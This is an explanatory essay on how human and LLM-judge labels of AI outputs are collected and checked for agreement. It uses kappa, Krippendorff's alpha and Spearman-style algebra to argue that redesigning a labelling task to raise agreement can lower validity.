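# Making human labels of AI outputs less ambiguous, and what this costs in validity

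## How people label AI outputs, and how their agreement is measured

Developers of language models employ people, called raters, to judge what the models write. A rater's answer about one item, such as "yes", "4 out of 5" or "A is better than B", is called a label. Developers use these labels to train models and to decide which of two models is better.

Raters often disagree. Two people who read the same answer to a medical question may disagree about whether it is true, and even more about whether it is good. Disagreement costs money, because each item then needs more raters, and it gives the model inconsistent labels to learn from. So developers redesign the task to raise agreement, which is how often raters give the same label to the same item. They replace "is this true?" with "does the cited source support this?", or "is this good?" with a checklist.

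The target question is what the developer, or anyone else overseeing the model, wants to know about an output. The replacement question is the one raters answer after the redesign. Labels are valid to the extent that they track the answer to the target question and support how people use them. A redesign can raise agreement while leaving validity unchanged or lowering it, and much of the difficulty is that agreement is far easier to measure than validity.

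### What the labels are for

Chat assistants get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that raters prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard version, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Raters then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, a second model that predicts raters' labels by scoring each output. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored higher.

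One formula connects scores to labels. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and training moves the scores until the choices that raters made come out as probable as possible. Suppose many raters compare the same two outputs and three in four choose A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then ln 3, about 1.1. If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero and the comparison gives the language model no push in either direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list what this procedure takes for granted: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when raters differ.

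Researchers also use labels to evaluate finished models. Human raters are slow and expensive, so a language model, called an LLM judge, often does the labeling instead. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its labels with human ones. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for instance, the judge matched the human label on 96.86% of rubric items (a rubric is a list of criteria that are checked separately, with the results combined into a score). The human raters had resolved their disagreements before the comparison, so this percentage doesn't show how often they initially disagreed.

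### The parts of a judgement task

A rater might be asked whether a chatbot's claim that moderate coffee drinking lowers the risk of heart disease is true. The item is whatever the rater judges, here one sentence, though it could be a whole answer or a pair of answers. The question is what the rater must decide about the item, here whether it is true. The evidence is anything else the rater sees, such as a search engine or the study the chatbot cited, though there may be none. The answer options might be yes and no, or a five-point scale, with or without "cannot tell". The instructions specify how to apply the question, for example whether a correlation is enough to make "lowers" true. If several raters judge the same item, the task also needs a rule for combining their labels.

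Developers can leave much of the labeling criteria to raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had raters chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. It largely let them define "helpful" by their own intuition, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Anthropic told raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies that contained dead web links.

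Majority vote is the most common way to combine labels from several raters. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) reviews 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or checking. It found only three datasets whose makers reported using a probabilistic method, which can give some raters more weight than others.

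### Why raters disagree, and what developers change

Raters can disagree for several reasons. A tired or hurried rater may skim the text and pick the wrong option, and one who lacks the relevant knowledge has to guess. Raters may also interpret an unclear question differently, as when "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. The text being rated can be ambiguous too, as when it mentions "moderate" coffee drinking, which may mean one cup a day or five. Finally, raters with different values can understand an answer in the same way and still disagree about whether a chatbot should have given it.

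It is often hard to tell from the labels which of these is at work. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models judged whether later research had "substantially resolved" a scientific question. The non-expert rater agreed least with the others. The instructions did not say how strictly to interpret "substantially", and the researchers suspected that raters had applied it with different degrees of scepticism. If they are right, a rater who seems careless or ignorant may instead be responding to an unclear question.

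Developers who want more agreement have a fairly small set of moves.

- Replace the question. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", then gave this up because it demanded too much speculation about how people would use the output. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.
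- Supply evidence. A rater who has the cited study open no longer depends on memory.
- Split the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when one preference had to cover both helpfulness and safety. When they judged the two separately they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.
- Change the answer options. Raters of aesthetic quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) ranked works more alike when they chose between two at a time than when they scored each on its own. The rank correlation between a single rater and the group ran from 0.777 to 0.923 with paired choices and from 0.714 to 0.870 with scores.
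- Add rulings on edge cases. The instructions for the coffee claim could lay down that a correlation is not enough to make "lowers" true.
- Drop hard items or dissenting raters. Anthropic's raters could mark how strong a preference was, and the company left the weakest ones out of its data.

Dropping items or raters can substantially change the judgements a dataset records, even though no rater has changed their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score prompts for harm from 0 to 100, and removed the raters who had scored similar prompts inconsistently. This flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters had given scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them raised the dataset's harm scores as well as making them more consistent.

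### From percent agreement to kappa

Klie and colleagues recommend labeling in cycles. Raters label a batch, the team checks the labels and revises the instructions or retrains the raters, and the process repeats until the labels are good enough. If the team uses agreement to judge whether the labels are good enough, when it stops revising depends on how it defines agreement.

Percent agreement, written Pₒ for "observed", is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Early RLHF teams mostly reported this figure. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers on Ziegler and colleagues' project agreed with one another on about 60% of choices among four outputs, and with their paid raters on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. In response, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used detailed instructions and constant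 contact with raters. Its raters then matched the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, a little more often than the researchers matched each other (73%).

The researchers' agreement varied widely around that 73%. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, about 80% when they compared a basic model's summary with a human reference, and about 95% after they had discussed the cases. Percent agreement therefore depends heavily on which pairs raters compare and whether they judge them independently. Taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

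The raters who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI had not screened and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters on about 63% of choices, a rate the company called poor.

It is tempting to rank these figures, and the ranking would be wrong. Someone who guesses among four options will match another guesser a quarter of the time, and someone who guesses between two will do so half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

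κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each gave every answer as often as before but without regard to the item. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each answer and adding up the products gives Pₑ. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and raters who systematically contradict each other score below 0. If all options come up equally often, InstructGPT's 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of 0.45, Anthropic's 63% to 0.26, and the 60% among Ziegler's researchers to 0.47, the highest of the three.

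Trained graders still disagree a good deal in recent work. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders with experience of business-school cases marked AI answers to such cases. Only 46.7% of their paired scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one case their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Each grader used a different rubric.

Comparing agreement rates across years is risky because the items being labeled also change. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had at least three experts compare two long AI-written research reports for each of more than 5,000 queries, and took the majority vote. They had first discarded weak reports and kept the best two for each query, because a model learns little from easy comparisons. This selection makes agreement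 harder to reach.

### The case of 100 claims

Suppose two raters check 100 claims from a chatbot. They first answer "Is this true?" for each claim and then, after a redesign of the labeling task, "Does the cited source support this?"

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 85 |
| Both say no | 30 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 15 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 15 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 70% | 90% |
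| Agreement expected by chance | 50.5% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Before the redesign, each rater says yes to 55 claims and no to 45. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39. After the redesign, each rater says yes to 90 and no to 10. Chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

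So a 20-point rise in percent agreement raises kappa by only 0.05. Even that small gain is uncertain, because with 100 claims the 95% margin of error, by the usual approximation, is about ±0.18 for the first kappa and ±0.33 for the second. Percent agreement rose mostly because both raters now say yes nearly all the time.

Agreement on the "no" labels fell after the redesign. When one rater said no, the other also said no in 30 of 45 cases (67%) before the redesign and in 5 of 10 (50%) afterwards. An overseer who wants to catch bad claims cares mostly about the "no" labels, so on this small sample the redesigned task is less dependable for that purpose than the old one, regardless of the overall agreement figure.

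Kappa can understate agreement when most items get the same answer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes this as the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low although raters agree on almost everything. Two raters in *PairPref* (2026) agreed on 99.5% of 200 comparisons and got a kappa of 0.000. This happens when one rater gives the same answer to every item and the other gives a different answer once. On another question, where the answers were more evenly spread, the same raters agreed on 99.25% of items and kappa was 0.985. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three raters checked whether steps of legal reasoning occurred in AI answers. They had 97% exact agreement but a kappa of 0.14, which the paper attributes to one dominant answer. That explanation is reasonable, but data with hardly any exceptions cannot establish that raters would recognise one.

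James mentions another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one answer is much more common than the other. It estimates chance agreement on a yes/no question as 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of yes. On the 100 claims, AC1 rises from 0.41 before the redesign to 0.88 after it. The redesign therefore looks like a large improvement by AC1 and almost none by kappa, though both are calculated from the same 200 labels at each stage. The four lines of counts in the table are more informative than any of the coefficients.

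### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa handles two raters who choose among unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters, with missing labels and with numerical scales, because it starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For yes/no labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it can be the squared difference, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts less than one between 1 and 5.

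The choice of distance can change alpha substantially. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five observers judged how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-step scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha is 0.48 if every mismatch counts as a full disagreement, but 0.76 if the calculation takes the order of the steps into account, because most mismatches were only one step apart.

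Hayes and Krippendorff also object to kappa itself, because it can rise when one rater is more lenient than the other. Suppose that, before the redesign, the first rater had said yes and the second no on all 30 of the 100 claims where they disagreed. Percent agreement would still be 70%, but kappa would rise from 0.39 to 0.44, because raters with different habits would agree less often by chance. The redesign produced the same increase. Alpha would stay at 0.40, because it pools both raters' labels before estimating chance agreement.

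Conventions for how high agreement should be vary widely, and few teams commit to a threshold beforehand. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set floors in advance of 0.80 and 0.667 for alpha among its experts, as a condition for calling an LLM judge adequate. The experts reached 0.53 and 0.49, so the paper gives no verdict on either of its judges.

This was cautious, given that the judges' average kappa with an expert was 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.48 between two experts. Such results are common. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people recruited online assessed 900 chatbot responses, with about five people assessing each response. Alpha was 0.320 between one person and the average of the others, and 0.583 between an LLM judge and the human average. The researchers took this as support for the judge. But an average of five people's ratings contains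 less random error than one person's, and a judge that makes few random errors will match that average more closely than a distracted person can, even if the judge and most of the people share the same mistake.

### Errors that raters share

Reliability is the share of variation in labels that would recur if other raters repeated the task. Agreement among independent raters is good evidence of reliability but poor evidence that the labels are right, because raters who make the same mistake also agree.

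Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, ran 63,000 simulations in which five simulated raters labelled artificial documents with known true labels. A fifth of the documents belonged to the category of interest. In some runs the raters made random errors, in some each had a separate bias, and in some all five had the same bias. The researchers compared alpha with the F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines the share of yes labels that were correct with the share of true cases that received a yes.

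When annotators shared a bias, alpha could still reach acceptable levels, but the labels were less accurate at every level of alpha. Biases that differed between annotators did less harm than random errors at the same alpha, because they tended to cancel out. Two datasets with an alpha of 0.8 can therefore differ in quality, and this difference can't be detected from the labels alone. The size of the difference in practice depends on how strong and how common shared biases are, which a simulation has to assume.

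Oschatz and colleagues list unclear instructions, too little training and a shared way of seeing things among the causes of shared errors. A redesign usually rewrites the instructions. If a developer adds a mistaken ruling on an edge case, every conscientious rater will follow it and make the same error, and alpha will rise. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that if education researchers define a pupil's engagement as raising a hand, raters will agree well but miss every pupil who is quietly engaged. James notes that time pressure can have a similar effect, because hurried raters fall back on superficial cues.

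The simulation also included the popular data-cleaning method of keeping only the items on which all raters agree. This was the worst of the three strategies the researchers tried, behind majority vote and a single rater per document. Unanimous items are easy cases, so the test score of a model trained and tested only on them overstates its performance. With a shared bias and an alpha of 0.4 before cleaning, the observed F1 score was on average 0.15 to 0.2 higher than the true one, and in the worst runs 0.5 higher.

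LLM judges may be especially prone to making the same errors. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two frontier models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items, with a kappa of 0.60, three times that of the two human raters. Both models agreed only weakly with either human. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a model to rewrite the rubric clauses on which a panel of five judges differed most. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but the judges came no closer to the human raters. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the paper's preset criteria.

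### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these measures compare one rater with another. Few teams check whether a rater would give the same item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched a library of more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found 56 that reported this check.

They then ran their own test, in which 16 raters labelled 50 items in each of four tasks and labelled the same items again two weeks later. Overall, raters repeated their earlier label 74.2% of the time. The rate was lowest for judging sentiment (69.2%) and highest for judging whether a phrase refers to something (80.5%). The most consistent rater repeated 81.5% of their labels.

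Two different raters in this study gave the same label 66.7% of the time, so about 33 of every 100 judgements differed between two people, compared with about 26 when the same person labelled the item again a fortnight later. Most of the apparent disagreement between people would therefore have appeared even if one person had labelled everything twice. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary data, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed. The study was also small, with sixteen raters. However, an earlier study of hate speech found that raters agreed with themselves at nearly the same rate, 74.5%, over a similar interval.

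People can be inconsistent even when judging answers to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to questions they had once asked. Ten of them repeated the task after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They kept their preference 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", but 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. Dropping the hard items is defensible here, but it means the model's 72.8% accuracy applies only to choices that users felt strongly about.

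Ghafouri and colleagues found a more extreme case in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people scored on a scale up to 100. On three occasions, one rater saw "Hello" answered with a standard offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. These scores seem unlikely to reflect a stable opinion.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of consistency together to find out why raters disagree. If each rater is consistent but raters differ from one another, the disagreement probably reflects their perspectives and may carry information worth keeping. If raters also contradict themselves, the more likely causes are an ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work. The idea is sensible, but their own check did not support it. Two researchers sorted items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and the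 categories did not explain the patterns in the labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat tests also miss consistent misunderstandings. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give steady answers even if the developer meant something else. Finding such a mismatch takes different methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the question.

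## Validity, and how it can fall while agreement rises

A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" gives reliable labels, but they measure informativeness instead of helpfulness. Psychologists had this problem with their tests long before anyone labelled AI outputs, and most of the terms for it come from them.

### What makes a label valid

An employer who gives applicants a block-sorting test may only want to predict how well they will work, and can validate the test simply by comparing scores with later performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no available measurement adequately represents the quality of interest. For instance, a psychiatrist's opinion cannot settle whether a test measures rigidity if the psychiatrist called a patient rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter. Researchers then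 have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the scores correlate with only the things they should.

Like rigidity, "helpful" and "good" have no outside standard to check labels against. "True" is sometimes easier, because people can check some claims against the world, but a developer who could easily do that for every claim would have little need for raters' opinions.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate a test's validity as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the quality the test is meant to measure. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity, a tentative lower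 bound for the share that comes from creativity is 36% (0.60 squared). Even after two experiments, the estimate still has a wide range, from 36% to 84%.

Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, extended the idea to what people do with scores. In this account, validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the "interpretations and actions" that people base on scores, and it comes in degrees. Labels can therefore be valid enough for one purpose but not for another, so labels that are reliable for picking the better of two models may be no good for finding the false sentence in an answer.

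Sijtsma (2009) argues in *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification* that agreement among raters can be part of the study of validity but cannot replace it. He was replying to Rossiter, who had proposed, roughly, that expert agreement is enough to settle what a question measures in marketing research. An example that Sijtsma uses for another purpose shows why it is not enough. Many children who learn that stick A is longer than stick B, and B longer than C, can infer that A is longer than C. Piaget took this for logical reasoning, and a panel of psychologists at the time might well have agreed. Later studies fitted better with a theory that children rely on a vague impression, such as that the sticks get shorter to the right.

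### Leaving things out and letting things in

A question can miss its target by leaving out part of it, which test specialists call construct underrepresentation, or by measuring something outside it, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. When a replacement question loses validity because it leaves out part of the target question, the loss is called narrowing.

A chatbot might claim, citing a study, that moderate coffee drinking lowers the risk of heart disease. A rater asked whether the study supports the claim can correctly answer yes even if ten better studies found the opposite, because the question leaves out the quality of the source. A rater asked whether the claim is true may answer yes because the chatbot wrote it fluently. A redesign that replaces "true" with "supported" may well reduce the influence of style, but it also narrows the question.

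Narrowing what the labels measure often raises agreement, because the part a redesign leaves out tends to be the part raters disagreed about. Irrelevant influences lower agreement when they differ between raters and raise it when raters share them, for example when all of them slightly overvalue long answers.

Both faults occur in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them doesn't test calculation with large numbers, where language models struggle. Other benchmarks measure the ability to follow formatting rules as well as the skill they are meant to test. Of the benchmarks the paper reviewed, 21.1% require a specific output format, which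 can itself be hard for a model to produce.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A better BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning, and recent commercial releases often include no other bias benchmark. However, bias benchmarks may also rank models differently because "bias" covers several distinct things and each benchmark measures a different one, a weakness in the comparison that the researchers acknowledge for safety benchmarks generally.

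### Definitions and instructions

Whether clearer instructions raise agreement without reducing validity depends on what they change. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) offers a four-level framework for working this out. The top level, the background concept, is everything people might understand by a word. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, the systematized concept. They then build instruments to apply the definition, such as instructions for raters and rules for combining labels, and use these to produce the measurements.

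Suppose a team wants to measure how much demeaning text about social groups a chatbot produces. It selects some groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and defines demeaning text by a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. Raters then count the patterns. Wallach and colleagues describe how a colleague of the team might notice that the list omits common slurs, and how people with disabilities might point out that calling them "inspirational" can also be demeaning. The raters could agree on every count and still miss both, because the definition omits them and the raters see only the instructions.

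Wallach and colleagues think that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, whose makers gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one. If a developer adds a rule to stop them disagreeing, the developer is settling a dispute about the concept, though the rule may look like a routine clarification of the instructions.

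Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, refined their definitions in this way before building a dataset of online comments. In a first pilot, crowdworkers judged whether posts showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. After the team rewrote the definitions, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in a second pilot. The final version defines a curious comment as one that tries to clarify something or asks follow-up questions to understand better. Raters can apply that more easily than the word "curiosity" alone, but someone who muses about a topic without doing either might be curious and not qualify. The alphas don't show how common such cases are, and Schmer-Galunder and colleagues say that agreement doesn't reveal whether the measured concepts are valid.

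Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers address validity. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 publications that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and the standard was lenient, since authors could meet it by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. These percentages also depend on human labels, and when two experts reviewed the same publication, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.52.

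### The argument that more reliability cannot hurt

Reliability is necessary for validity, since labels that consist of random noise track nothing. But raising reliability can still lower validity, so a developer can't defend a redesign just by showing that it makes labels more reliable.

Let T be the true value of the target for an item, such as how accurate an answer is. Let C be the average label the item would receive from infinitely many raters. C may differ from T. Each rater's label is C plus a random error. Reliability (R) is the share of the variance in single labels that comes from C, which equals the correlation between the labels of two raters who label the same items independently.

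Now average the labels of k raters. The random errors have no connection with T, so the average varies together with T only to the extent that C does, and their covariance is the same:

cov(average, T) = cov(C, T)

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations (sd). Dividing both sides by sd(average) × sd(T) gives

corr(average, T) = corr(C, T) × sd(C) / sd(average)

The last fraction, squared, is the share of the variation in the averaged labels that comes from C. That share is the reliability of the average, R_k, so

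corr(average, T) = corr(C, T) × √R_k

This is a version of Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for unreliable measurements, which Revelle (2024) describes in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*. The first factor, the convergent correlation, measures how closely what raters converge on follows the target. The other factor depends only on noise.

If the raters' errors are independent, averaging k labels divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average then follows from that of a single rater by the Spearman-Brown formula:

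R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Since no correlation exceeds 1, labels can correlate with the target at most at √R_k, so reliability is necessary for validity. A single rater's labels can reach at most 0.63 if their reliability is 0.40, and 0.95 if it is 0.90. But raising this limit raises validity only if the convergent correlation does not fall enough to cancel the gain. It does not fall when a developer adds more raters of the same kind or gets raters to stop clicking the wrong button, because neither step changes what raters converge on, whereas rewriting the question does.

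Suppose the original question, "is this true?", has a reliability of 0.40 and a convergent correlation of 0.95. The raters disagree a great deal, but their errors scatter around something very close to the target. The replacement question has a reliability of 0.90 and a convergent correlation of 0.70.

| Raters per item | Reliability, original | Reliability, replacement | Correlation with target, original | Correlation with target, replacement |
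|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

With one rater per item, the redesigned question improves validity. With two raters it lowers validity, and with five it lowers it substantially, even though the redesigned question has higher reliability in every row but the last. Adding raters averages out independent noise but does not restore what the redesigned question omits, so two raters on the original question produce more valid labels than any number of raters on the redesigned one.

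The same formula gives the break-even point. With one rater per item, the replacement is better as long as its convergent correlation is above 0.63, a third below the original 0.95. With two raters the correlation has to be above 0.74, and with five above 0.84. The more labels per item a developer can afford, the less narrowing it should accept to raise agreement.

A redesign therefore does best when each item has only one label, as is often the case in training data for reward models. However, a reward model learns from many similar items at once, so random errors in their labels should partly cancel, while an omission from the question affects every label. A team that collects one label for each of 50,000 items may be closer to the lower rows of the table than to the first.

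Sometimes a replacement improves both factors. Cronbach and Meehl describe how thermometers, which at first could be judged only against the human sense of heat, came to replace it. Part of the case for the thermometer was that observers agreed better about the height of the mercury than about how hot something felt. The readings were also more regular, with different samples of one material having nearly the same melting point. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat.

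### When raters' errors are not independent

The numbers in the example are invented, but a reliability around 0.40 isn't unusual. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people scored AI interpretations of remarks on three criteria, and a single person's scores had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such raters' scores would have a reliability of 0.83 to 0.86.

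Averaging can raise correlations about as much as the algebra predicts. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, had three LLM judges and three people score the same items. One judge and one person correlated at about 0.65 on average, while the mean of the judges and the mean of the people correlated at 0.78. The judges correlated with one another at about 0.83 and the people at 0.71. Given the 0.65, 0.83 and 0.71, the formula for averaging on both sides predicts 0.77, close to the observed 0.78. It also implies that the correlation would level off at about 0.85 even with very large panels of the same kind. The remaining gap below 1 would come from a difference between what judges and people converge on, which averaging would not remove.

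Such calculations assume above all that each rater's errors are independent of the others'. Suppose the five raters on the original question train together, and half the variance in each rater's errors becomes common to all five. Averaging cannot remove the common half. The correlation between their average rating and the target drops from 0.83 to 0.69, no better than the replacement's, while the correlation between any two raters rises from 0.40 to 0.70. A team that looked only at agreement would conclude that the training had worked.

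A mistaken rule in the instructions affects every possible rater, so the error it causes becomes part of what raters converge on. The first formula still holds, but the convergent correlation is lower.

LLM judges often violate the assumption. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), models from three families diagnosed why school pupils were struggling in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed more with one another than with the human consensus, and they differed from it in the same directions. Adding a fourth model with the same tendencies would make the panel's average more reliable but barely more accurate. Calling these differences errors depends on trusting the human consensus, which can also be wrong.

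The formulas also make the lesser assumptions that raters are interchangeable and that labels are numbers a developer can sensibly average. Yes/no labels qualify if the developer uses the share of raters who said yes, but the formulas don't apply to a majority vote, which discards the size of the majority. Reliability also depends on the items, so the same raters will look more reliable on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers than on a set of middling ones. The convergent correlation is the hardest quantity to find because measuring it requires some independent access to the target.

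### The attenuation paradox

Psychometricians found that raising a test's reliability can reduce its validity, even when nobody changes the question. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the discovery to Gulliksen in 1945 and the name to Loevinger in 1954. Gulliksen had found that a test is most reliable when its questions correlate highly with one another and about half the test-takers get each one right. Tucker pointed out in 1946 that if every question in such a test were perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. The test could divide people into two groups but could not rank anyone within them.

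The same can happen with raters who give yes/no labels. Suppose ten raters judge whether answers are helpful. If all ten use exactly the same threshold, each answer gets ten yeses or none. If their thresholds vary a little, a barely helpful answer might get six yeses and a very helpful one ten, so the count gives some information about how helpful each answer is.

If helpfulness follows a bell curve, half the answers lie above the line, and each rater adds independent random error before answering, then the share of yeses correlates with helpfulness at 0.86 when two raters' labels correlate at 0.23. That correlation with helpfulness rises to 0.90 when the labels correlate at 0.44, but falls to 0.80 when the raters agree perfectly. This is consistent with the earlier formula. As the raters come to agree, what they converge on changes from a gradual slope into a single step, and the convergent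 correlation falls from 0.96 when the labels correlate at 0.44 to 0.80 when agreement is perfect.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the usual correlation coefficient is unsuitable here because it assumes a straight-line relationship. With a coefficient that allows for curves, the paradox remains, but over a smaller range. Lord also thought that people greatly overestimated how often it occurs in real testing. The results for the ten raters support this. When their labels correlate at 0.60, which is higher than for most human raters of AI outputs, the result is still 0.90, and the harm is appreciable only when agreement is close to perfect. Narrowing can lower validity even when agreement is well short of that.

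Lord also questioned whether a single validity coefficient for a whole group means much. How well a test discriminates for a specific decision matters more. A developer that wants to rank answers by helpfulness loses information if its raters all use the same cutoff. But if the developer only wants to block answers below that cutoff, perfect agreement is ideal, as long as the cutoff is in the right place.

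Other specialists mostly continued as before. Engelhard recounts in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* that Gulliksen left the paradox out of a 1950 textbook on test theory. Tucker accepted the mathematics but advised that it was "safer for the reliabilities to be too high". Humphreys went furthest. In 1956 he rejected the underlying theory and proposed another, which resolves the paradox but, Engelhard notes, has anomalies of its own.

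### Why validity tends to lose

Clifton (2020), in *Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions*, argues that validity and reliability often conflict when psychologists build a questionnaire, from choosing the content of its questions to deciding their order. Psychologists officially rank validity above reliability, but according to Clifton they settle most of these conflicts in favor of reliability. The conflict arises from systematic error that several questions share. If all the questions in a survey of kindness also partly measure people's wish to look good, the answers become more consistent with one another but less informative about kindness.

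Revelle and Garner (2023), in *Dart Boards vs. Fishing Nets*, give a simple example of the conflict. In their example, four questions each correlate 0.2 with an outcome. If the questions correlate 0.4 with one another, their internal consistency is 0.73 and their total score correlates 0.27 with the outcome. If they correlate only 0.1 with one another, internal consistency falls to 0.31, far below what most psychologists would accept, but the total score's correlation with the outcome rises to 0.35, because questions that are less alike add more information to the total.

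The same arithmetic applies to raters. If the members of two panels track the target equally well as individuals, the panel whose members agree less has an average that tracks the target better, because its members' errors are less alike. A developer who selects raters for agreement could therefore end up with the worse panel. But this assumes that the raters are equally good individually, and raters who disagree because they are careless are usually worse.

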